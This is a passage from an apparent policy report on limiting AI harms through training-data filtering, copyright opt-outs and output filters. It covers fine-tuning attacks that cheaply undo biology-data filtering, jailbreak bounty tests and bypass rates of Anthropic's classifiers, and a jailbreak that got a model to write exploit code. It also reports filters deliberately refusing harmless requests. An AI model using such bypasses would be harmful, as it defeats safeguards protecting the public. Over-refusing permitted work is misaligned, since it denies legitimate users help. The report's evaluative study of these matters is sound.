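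Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found a smaller recovery. They tested whether the model could predict an important property of a virus that was absent from both the original training and the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59 and a specialist tool scored 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so an attacker would do better with the existing tool, at least for this task. A former AI engineer with no biology background has since used a coding agent to repeat part of this work in a weekend for about $760. For this reason, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, want tighter control over access to new data on dangerous pathogens.

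Neither group could say how much of the lost ability had come back, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison possible in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training filtered and unfiltered versions of protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

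Filtering made the models worse with viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. One test compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a score where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23.

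Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then brought the models almost to the level of their unfiltered counterparts. The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost between $47 and $79. It made the models slightly worse at other proteins, which would hardly matter to an attacker.

The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. Nobody has a good way to convert their prediction scores into a risk that someone will make a pathogen. The cost of restoring the ability rose with model size, which gives some hope for filtering the training data of larger models. Between the two biggest models, it rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, restoring the ability in a protein model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000, which would deter a curious student but not a well-funded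 group.

### How "orders of magnitude" can cost $50

Maiwald and colleagues write that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after training. They also calculate that someone could undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Both statements are true because undoing the other safeguards costs almost nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks in about 17 hours on two chips. Maiwald and colleagues estimate from this that one full attack takes close to ten hours of chip time, or $50 at $5 an hour. With 10,000 steps in an attack, each step costs about half a cent.

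| Steps needed to undo the safeguard | Cost of computing |
|---|---|
| 100 | $0.50 |
| 500 | $2.50 |
| 10,000 | $50 |

A safeguard that lasts 10,000 steps instead of 100 is a hundred times more resistant, but overcoming it costs the attacker only $49.50 more. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 measures how little their filtered model learned about medicine, but a model that knows very little can still learn quickly. When they fine-tuned the models on medical text, the one trained with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text to catch up as a model that had gone through a leading unlearning method.

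The $50 estimate also leaves out the cost of data, because it assumes that the attacker already has a suitable collection of text. O'Brien and colleagues used a biology collection from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the collection contained only fairly harmless material. They think collecting good data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require an expert. This barrier is much lower for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

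Filtering is therefore most useful when the missing data is hard to get. To make it work for biological models, a government would also have to control the most dangerous new datasets. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this when they removed only certain families of viruses from the training data. The model got worse at those families but stayed about as good at the others, so it could not easily fill the gap from related data.

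It is less clear whether filtering will become harder to undo as language models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning text, as a share of their training text, to undo the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a greater share. The two teams used different kinds of model and data, and neither tested a model close in size to a leading commercial system.

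### Harms that need the data and harms that don't

Other researchers had tried to make models less toxic by removing toxic text from the training data, with disappointing results. Sometimes the filtered models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can withhold precise knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data, but not a general tendency such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests or rudeness, which requires few special facts.

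The same reasoning helps with copyright, likeness and privacy. How well a filter prevents each harm depends mainly on whether the model needs the particular material the filter removes.

| Harm | What the model needs | Does leaving data out prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A word-for-word copy of a novel | Its text, usually repeated many times | Yes, if the filter also catches long quotations |
| A private person's home address | A page that contains it | Yes, unless the system can search the web |
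| Specialist help with a weapon | Technical text or data | Partly, until someone supplies the data |
| A famous cartoon character | Pictures of it from any source | Rarely, because the pictures are everywhere |
| An artist's style | General skill and some examples | Only until a user supplies examples |
| Abuse images of children | The ability to depict children and adult sexual content | Only if the developer leaves out one of the two |
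| A cloned voice | Other people's speech and a short clip | No |
| A guess about someone's private life | General knowledge and something she wrote | No |

Stable Diffusion's developers took training pictures from LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to child sexual abuse images, more than 1,000 of which outside experts had confirmed. LAION took the dataset offline, removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

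Removing these pictures is right whatever effect it has on the model, because each copy is illegal and harms the child in it. But Thiel noted that a model can combine things it has learned separately. An image generator can draw an astronaut riding a horse without having seen a photograph of one. Similarly, a model that has learned to depict both children and adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none.

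To prevent this by filtering, a developer has to leave out one of two lawful subjects. Stability AI chose to remove adult images when it trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the company relaxed it in the next version a few weeks later. Because the weights were public, users could put adult content back by fine-tuning the model. The biology filters have the same weakness, but adult images are much easier to find than the material those filters remove.

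**Voices.** In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. It had trained on thousands of voices, but the person it imitated did not have to be among them. A developer could therefore remove all of our singer's songs from its training data, and a user with a clip of her could still copy her voice. This supports the earlier prediction that rules on training data would do little to protect likeness.

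Removing her songs would still prevent a user from getting an imitation by typing only her name, provided the model has never connected her name with her voice. The user would have to find a recording and upload it, which would give a hosted service a chance to check for consent. For someone running an open-weight model at home, the extra step would add a few minutes' work.

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether language models could guess personal details from Reddit comments. In one example, the writer mentioned waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work but never said where he lived. Hook turns are a well-known feature of driving in Melbourne. The strongest model, GPT-4, guessed details such as location, age and income, and its first guess matched the researchers' own labels about 85% of the time.

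A developer could delete all of this man's comments without preventing the guess, because a user can paste in a new one. The model relies on general knowledge of cities and traffic, which a developer can't sensibly remove. As with the biology questions that came with a paper's summary, the model did not need to learn the key information in training. Europe's right to object to training would keep his posts out of the dataset but would not protect him from the guess.

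Filtering training data by source misses copies of a character that appear elsewhere. For example, one image generator learned Mickey Mouse from personal photographs, without any official pictures. To exclude him, a filter would have to recognise him on T-shirts, birthday cakes and theme-park souvenirs, often in pictures whose captions don't mention him.

Style is even harder to keep out of a model, since it isn't tied to any one picture. The second version of Stable Diffusion was worse than the first at imitating Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes whose name many users had put in their prompts. Fans then used his paintings to fine-tune an add-on, which they shared online. The earlier experiment that cheaply fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' books suggests that prose style is just as easy to restore. A right to keep her novels out of the original training data does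 little for an author like Inés if someone else can add them afterwards.

Filtering works better against word-for-word copying. The models that could recite much of *Harry Potter* could not recite novels published after their training ended. Filtering also works better for private facts. A model can't recite a woman's address if the only page containing it was left out of the training data, although a chatbot with a search engine may still find the page.

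An attacker also has less to gain from undoing the filter in these cases than in the biology ones. To restore a missing novel or address by fine-tuning, he would first need to have it, and then he would not need the model to get it. Fine-tuning on viral sequences can give him something new, because the model may then make predictions about viruses it was not trained on. Filtering is therefore a fairly dependable protection against leaks of particular texts and facts, even in an open-weight model, but a much weaker one against abilities that a model can build from public data.

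## Can outsiders tell what a model was trained on, and license it?

A developer can dependably keep a model from reciting a novel by leaving it out of the training data, but the novelist usually can't check whether the developer did so. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) reports a survey for a British government impact assessment in which 22% of artists said that developers had used their work for AI training and 63% were unsure. An artist who wants to find out can read what the developer publishes, look for crawlers in her website's records, test the finished model or sue.

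### What developers have to publish

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from, when they collected it and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in their early disclosures that their data may include copyrighted material, but gave little detail. That acknowledgment doesn't help Inés, since the same is true of nearly every large model.

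A summary can still provide a lead. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI trained its Grok model on her drawings. She might learn the source of a dataset and when xAI collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. She can search the dataset herself if it is public, like LAION's collection of image links, but not if the company gathered the data with its own crawler.

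xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and would compel speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. California has urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal, saying that transparency for the public is "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI asked the court on November 18, 2026 to reverse it, and the judges had not published a decision ten days later. If summaries as vague as the early ones satisfy the law, xAI has few secrets to lose. Its objection would be stronger against a law that told Inés what she wants to know.

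Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect opt-outs, and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, requires developers to name the main public datasets they used and to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. A newspaper with a large archive could find its website on such a list, but a photographer's small portfolio site probably wouldn't appear.

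Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from these developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2025, which include most of the models that copyright owners have sued over.

Some American legislators want more specific disclosure. The TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress, would let copyright owners subpoena developers for records of their works, and the CLEAR Act would require notice for each work. California's AB 412 would have made developers answer owners who asked about their works, but legislators delayed it in July 2025. Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, welcomed the delay on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which saw the bill as a threat to small developers. Tracing the owners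 of everything it had scraped would be expensive for a small company. A search tool would cost much less, because owners would look for their own works.

### Telling crawlers to stay away

A website owner can ask crawlers not to collect her pages by placing a file called robots.txt at a standard address on her site. Two lines are enough to ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay out, one naming the crawler, GPTBot, and the other barring it from every page. The convention dates from 1994 and relies on cooperation, since a crawler can ignore the file.

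A robots.txt file also applies only to the site that hosts it, so the photographer's file has no effect on a travel blog's copy of our lighthouse photograph. She has to know a crawler's name to block it, unless she blocks all crawlers, which removes her site from search engines.

Google introduced a separate tag, Google-Extended, in 2023 so that websites could refuse AI training and stay in its search results. In March 2024 France's competition authority fined Google €250 million, partly over its use of news content for its chatbot, then called Bard. The authority found that publishers at first had to block Google's crawling altogether to opt out, and that Bard kept using sites that had set the new tag. Google told the authority that an opt-out applied only to the future, because it could not remove sites from models that had already used them. In June 2026 British regulators told Google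 to give publishers control over how their content appears in AI answers (Brooker, 2026, *Google accepts need for ‘new value exchange’ with publishers*).

Newer standards let owners express more than a yes or no. Really Simple Licensing adds machine-readable licence terms, so a publisher can allow search, charge for training and refuse everything else. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common vocabulary for such preferences. These schemes still depend on the crawler's cooperation. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, goes further and has blocked known AI crawlers by default for new customers since July 2025.

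A crawler can get around a block by identifying itself as an ordinary web browser. The *New York Times* alleges in its lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity that undeclared crawlers identified themselves as Google Chrome after the newspaper's site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler.

Bots do not reliably obey robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives*, tracked 130 self-declared bots on their university's websites for 40 days while varying the file's instructions. Bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging bots, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in this finding, but the true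 share could be higher because disguised bots are hard to count. A publishing executive told Press Gazette in 2026 that AI companies had ignored his file and scraped his site more than 12 million times in three months.

Publishers have meanwhile refused AI crawling much more often. An audit of 14,000 web domains, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), examined the sources of C4, a widely used training dataset. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers had grown to cover about 5% of C4's text and at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. The sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4's text, so many owners had refused only in terms that crawlers could not read.

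### Whether silence can count as permission

Developers treat a missing robots.txt instruction as permission, and OpenAI is now defending that practice in court for ChatGPT's browsing feature, which fetches pages when a user asks a question. When OpenAI announced the feature in March 2023, it said its crawler would obey robots.txt. Employees at the *Times* discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper did not fully block the crawler until April 2024, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. OpenAI argues that the *Times* gave it an implied license for any copies made in between. It relies on *Field v. Google*, a 2006 case in which an author knew how to stop Google from showing stored copies of his pages and chose not to.

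The argument has some force against a company whose staff had read the announcement and could have added two lines to a file, but much less against a freelance photographer who has never heard of GPTBot. It also doesn't apply to training before 2023, because OpenAI built the web datasets for GPT-2 and GPT-3 years before it told publishers how to refuse its crawlers. By the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers.

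In 2024 the UK proposed a text-and-data-mining exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's, but it has since dropped this as its preferred option. Kochetkov reports that the government concluded small creators would suffer most, since they would be less likely than larger owners to opt out. The main argument for an opt-out is that a developer cannot ask millions of people individually. But owners also need a reliable way to refuse and some way to notice when a crawler ignores the refusal, and most currently have neither.

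### Testing the finished model

Membership inference tests are meant to determine from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. They usually measure how well the model predicts the text, on the theory that it predicts text from its training data better. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues ran several such tests on language models whose training data was public, and most did barely better than guessing. A large model trains on most passages only once or a few times, and it can predict a well-written sentence that wasn't in its training data just as well.

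Some tests that seemed to detect training data had measured other differences between texts, such as their age. Researchers often compared texts from before a model's training ended with texts from afterwards. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that a program with no access to the model could tell the two groups apart better than these tests, using clues such as the dates a text mentions.

Even a fairly good test of whether a model was trained on a novel can mislead its author. Suppose a developer trained on 100 of 1,000 mystery novels, and a test identifies half of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 50 novels that the developer used and 45 that it did not, so a flagged novel has only about a 53% chance of having been used.

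Nobody can measure the 5% properly, either. To find out how often the test would wrongly accuse this developer of using her novel, a researcher would have to train the same model without it many times, as Jie Zhang and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). They accept two kinds of evidence. One is a long passage that the model recites, as in the studies of memorised books. The other requires the author to plan ahead.

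Suppose Inés writes 1,000 nonsense sentences, picks one at random and hides it on the web page where she publishes a story. Later she checks the probability a new model assigns to each sentence. If the developer never used her page, the hidden sentence has exactly a one-in-1,000 chance of ranking first. She doesn't need a second model for comparison, because she chose the sentence at random.

Hiding a sentence in a document works only for future writing, and only if the model learns the sentence. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues at Imperial College London tried this in 2024 on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Even when a sentence was repeated 1,000 times in a document, their test for whether the model had trained on it scored about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer that removes duplicates would probably delete the repetitions. Inés would also need the probabilities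 the model assigns to words, which hosted services usually hide.

The *Times* litigation shows how much outside testing can miss. According to OpenAI's brief, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the 10.8 million works in the case, or at most about 280,000. Yet the same experts contend that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the works, at least 22 times as many. OpenAI replies that there is no evidence that it copied the other 4.5 million.

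Checking whether a work is in the training data is simple for anyone with access to the data. The *Times* seeks judgment without a trial only for articles where 80% of the three-word sequences also appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. A whole article is very unlikely to match that closely by coincidence. The publishers could apply this test only because a court had given them access to the data.

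### What the lawsuits brought out

It took years for the publishers suing OpenAI to get access to its training data. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" the data efficiently, and proposed letting the publishers inspect it on OpenAI's laptops in a secure room in San Francisco. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had been able to search the data, and had already looked for their articles, before the first of them sued. They say they learned this only in April 2026, at a second deposition that the court had ordered because OpenAI's witness was poorly prepared for the first. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), which followed at least fourteen earlier motions and eleven hearings, also accuses OpenAI of deleting billions of ChatGPT conversations.

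The court had not decided the motion by mid-October 2026. The motion also affects the argument about outputs, because the publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using a sample of 20 million chats that they call distorted. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word copies in that sample. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million more outputs, which ChatGPT generated before OpenAI installed a filter against reciting books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

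Documents unsealed in September 2026 show that a staff member told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall" and that he replied "ah nice", according to *New revelations in human & AI ‘Fair Use’ data tug of war* (Parekh, 2026). The publishers also say that OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles whose licence allowed only non-commercial uses.

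In a fuller version of their brief in October, the publishers alleged that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of its Bing search index between 2019 and 2022. Microsoft then ran a crawler for OpenAI and told staff to keep it secret, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). If so, a newspaper that searched its records for OpenAI's crawler would have found nothing.

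The publishers chose these passages, and the judge has not ruled on what they prove. A Microsoft scientist's memo called the scraping "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions", but Microsoft told AFP that the memo reflected one employee's perspective. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the publishers withdrew a study after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had helped fund it without disclosing this.

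The paywall evidence could matter legally, because how a developer obtained its copies has already decided one case. Judge Alsup excused Anthropic's training but not its pirated library, and Europe's mining exceptions cover only works the developer could lawfully access. California's summaries would not have revealed the paywall exchange, because the law requires developers to disclose whether they bought or licensed data but not how they got past a paywall.

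Litigation is a poor substitute for disclosure, though. The *Times* sued in December 2023, and a ruling is not expected until 2027, according to CP24's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* (2026). Few photographers could pay for even one of those eleven hearings. Other owners benefit only from what becomes public, and the number of pages Microsoft's crawler collected is still redacted. Bloomberg Industry Group, a news company, has asked the court to unseal more of the *Times*' allegations. The publishers don't object but Microsoft does, according to PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026).

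### What developers pay for

A developer has little reason to pay for material it can take unnoticed, so the licensing market has grown mainly around owners who can withhold their material or afford to sue. Google, for example, says it pays for "specialised, non-public content" but regards training on public web pages as fair use.

The largest reported licensing deals are with companies that hold large archives. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the *Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year. The *Times* says it spends close to $2 billion a year producing about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. Amazon's payment would cover a little over 1% of that, so it is useful extra income but could not replace the subscribers and advertisers who pay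 for the journalism.

Owners who can negotiate tend to ask for control over outputs as well. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors of some older non-fiction books $5,000 per title for a three-year AI training licence, to be split equally between author and publisher. Authors could refuse, and the terms barred the model from reproducing more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text. A contract like this requires the author's consent and limits outputs, protections she would struggle to win in court.

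Universal Music went further when it settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025. The companies agreed to build a licensed music service, planned for 2026, that would keep songs inside the platform. Udio almost immediately stopped letting people download their songs, which angered many users. The restriction keeps generated tracks from competing on Spotify, which a training licence alone would not do.

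Disney's agreement with OpenAI in December 2025 was mainly about outputs. It would have let people use Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make short videos of more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters, but it excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the deal fell through. Rights owners who rely on such deals for income depend on products that a developer can drop within months.

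### Paying everyone by law

A compulsory licence would let developers train on all lawfully available works for a fee fixed by law. In December 2025 a committee set up by the Indian government proposed one. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would pass the money to creators, and copyright owners could not refuse to let their works be used. The committee rejected an opt-out because small creators would struggle to use it and could not tell whether developers had complied. India's technology industry association, Nasscom, dissented, preferring an exception for data mining with an opt-out.

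If AI developers paid a share of their revenue to a central body, nobody would have to prove which works they had used. But the body would still have to decide how to divide the money. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and pays 1% of it, or $100 million. Divided equally among the five billion pictures in LAION's dataset, that comes to two cents each. To pay more to photographers whose work mattered more, the body would need the information about training data that owners lack now.

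Compulsory payment also removes the need for consent. The French designer who didn't want a far-right group generating images from his work would receive two cents and lose the right to refuse. The European Parliament opposes a similar idea, a global licence in return for a flat payment, although the member who drafted its report on copyright and AI suggested a fee of 5% to 7% of worldwide turnover for past use.

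Britain's collecting societies are developing a voluntary collective licence for authors and publishers. Kochetkov points out that it would not cover training outside the UK.

Small owners do badly under most of these arrangements. The U.S. Copyright Office predicted that developers would overlook them or offer them worse terms, and the British government found that most reported deals are between large rights holders and large developers. Google pays Reddit for posts, but the users who wrote them don't get the money. Creators who have signed away their copyright may also receive nothing unless their contracts entitle them to a share. Our singer's label could license her recordings to an AI company, and whether she is asked or paid depends on a contract she may have signed before such licences existed.

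## Can a model's operator stop forbidden outputs?

Some licensing deals, such as HarperCollins's, depend on an AI company blocking certain outputs. The operator of a hosted model can try to do this because every request and result passes through its servers. Its success depends on how easily software can recognise the forbidden material and on what the company loses when something gets through.

### The layers on a hosted model

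Operators usually combine several controls. The innermost is the refusal that a developer trains into the model. A model can refuse a request in wording it has never seen, but users can often get past this safeguard with prompts called jailbreaks. In tests described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a Claude model with no other protection refused only 14% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

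The operator can also add system instructions, text that the model reads before the user's message. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, give the example of an instruction to avoid content about real public figures. If a user then asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift, the model should refuse because the operator's instructions rank above the user's, even though the operator may only have wanted to prevent fake scandals. They reviewed 287 papers on system instructions and found contradictory claims about how reliably such instructions control a model. Both the EU's code of practice for AI developers and a US executive order treat system instructions as something governments can regulate. Neumann and colleagues warn that this may give regulators a "false sense of control", since they would be checking the instructions rather than the model's behavior.

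Filters are separate programs that check the request, the result or both. An operator can update a filter without retraining the model, but the filter recognises only the kinds of material its makers prepared it for.

Finally, the operator can check accounts. It can limit a powerful model to approved customers, look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and close accounts. A filter that reads one conversation can do none of this. But an operator often knows little about its customers beyond a payment card and an email address. Account checks also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for one of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5, so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more directly than monitoring training runs.

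### What a filter can look for

To build a filter, a developer needs a description of what to block and examples of both permitted and forbidden text. For its weapons filters, Anthropic wrote rules in plain English that, for example, allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated large numbers of permitted and forbidden conversations, and Anthropic trained the filters on them. This is possible because a chemist can say in advance which substances and procedures to forbid.

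Nobody can write such a list for outputs that are "too similar to a protected work". A filter would need a record of every protected work, and judges decide case by case how much shared expression is too much. Whether an output is allowed also depends on facts that the output doesn't show, such as whether the copyright has expired or the owner has granted a licence. For example, Disney's deal with OpenAI would have permitted a Mickey Mouse video that was otherwise forbidden.

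Some copying is easy to define, though. Software can compare generated text with a song's lyrics and stop the model after a few matching lines. An altered copy of the lighthouse photograph is much harder to catch.

Cybersecurity is also difficult, because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software and may send identical requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which the company calls a safety margin.

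### Testing the weapons filters

Anthropic has published two rounds of tests on filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier system, in which one filter read the user's request and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. They focused on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need accurate help with most of them.

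The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Some 183 took part, spending more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and no submitted report answered all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed, but a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer, so the system around a filter can fail even when the filter classifies everything correctly.

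The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more lenient version and tested it on the 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. The filters cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. The filters increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

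In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the filters, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four of the 339 participants had answered all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike a real attacker, participants had an automatic grader that told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

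*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, whose filter reads each answer together with the request because an answer can look innocent on its own. To save computing, a very lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more computing.

The team compared several versions by counting high-risk bypasses, which are attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

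| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One filter reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final version with the internal check | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The final version is clearly more efficient. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use. Its gain in security is less certain. Testers found one bypass in 198,000 attempts, but would have expected only about two if it were no stronger than the two versions before it. No tester found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours, but experts working outside the bounty programme found some in the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot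 of effort.

Most people a filter stops have done nothing wrong, because attackers are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, and 100 contain attacks like those in the 2025 test. About 86 of the attacks would succeed without filters, and about four with the 2025 filters. Those filters would also refuse around 3,800 harmless requests, if the measured increase in refusals is right. At the 2026 rate, the number would be about 500. These refusals probably fall heavily on chemists and biologists, whose ordinary questions look most like the forbidden ones.

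Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on the older filters, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They still worry that attackers will find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

### How much help there was to block

A filter against weapons questions is worth its drawbacks only if the unfiltered model would help someone make a weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory with the safety filters off. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest had only the ordinary internet. Over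 eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a virus commonly used in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The people with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, errors that a novice could not easily spot.

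The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible, since someone can know the right procedure and still be unable to carry it out in a lab. In 2025, novices' lack of practical skill probably protected the public more than any filter did. These results are weak evidence about people who already have the skill, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

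### Two models withdrawn in an evening

The US government soon had to decide how to respond to a jailbreak that unlocked only some of a model's forbidden outputs. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defense.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. The government cited national security but gave no specific details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reported that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. They had learned that Amazon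 researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected that the Amazon finding was narrow. Every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also argued that no company can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. This is persuasive on the facts Anthropic disclosed, because the order kept very little from an attacker. But the government has not described its evidence in comparable detail, and officials may have been worried about what else the method could unlock.

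The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a stricter filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on June 26, then lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

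The company has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much skill they require and how easily others could find them. Regulators will need a similar grading system if they want to set a performance rule for filters, since every operator would fail a rule that allowed no jailbreaks.

### Characters and faces in Sora 2

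OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on September 30, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* reported that copyright owners had to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear. OpenAI's policy was to include living performers only if they opted in.

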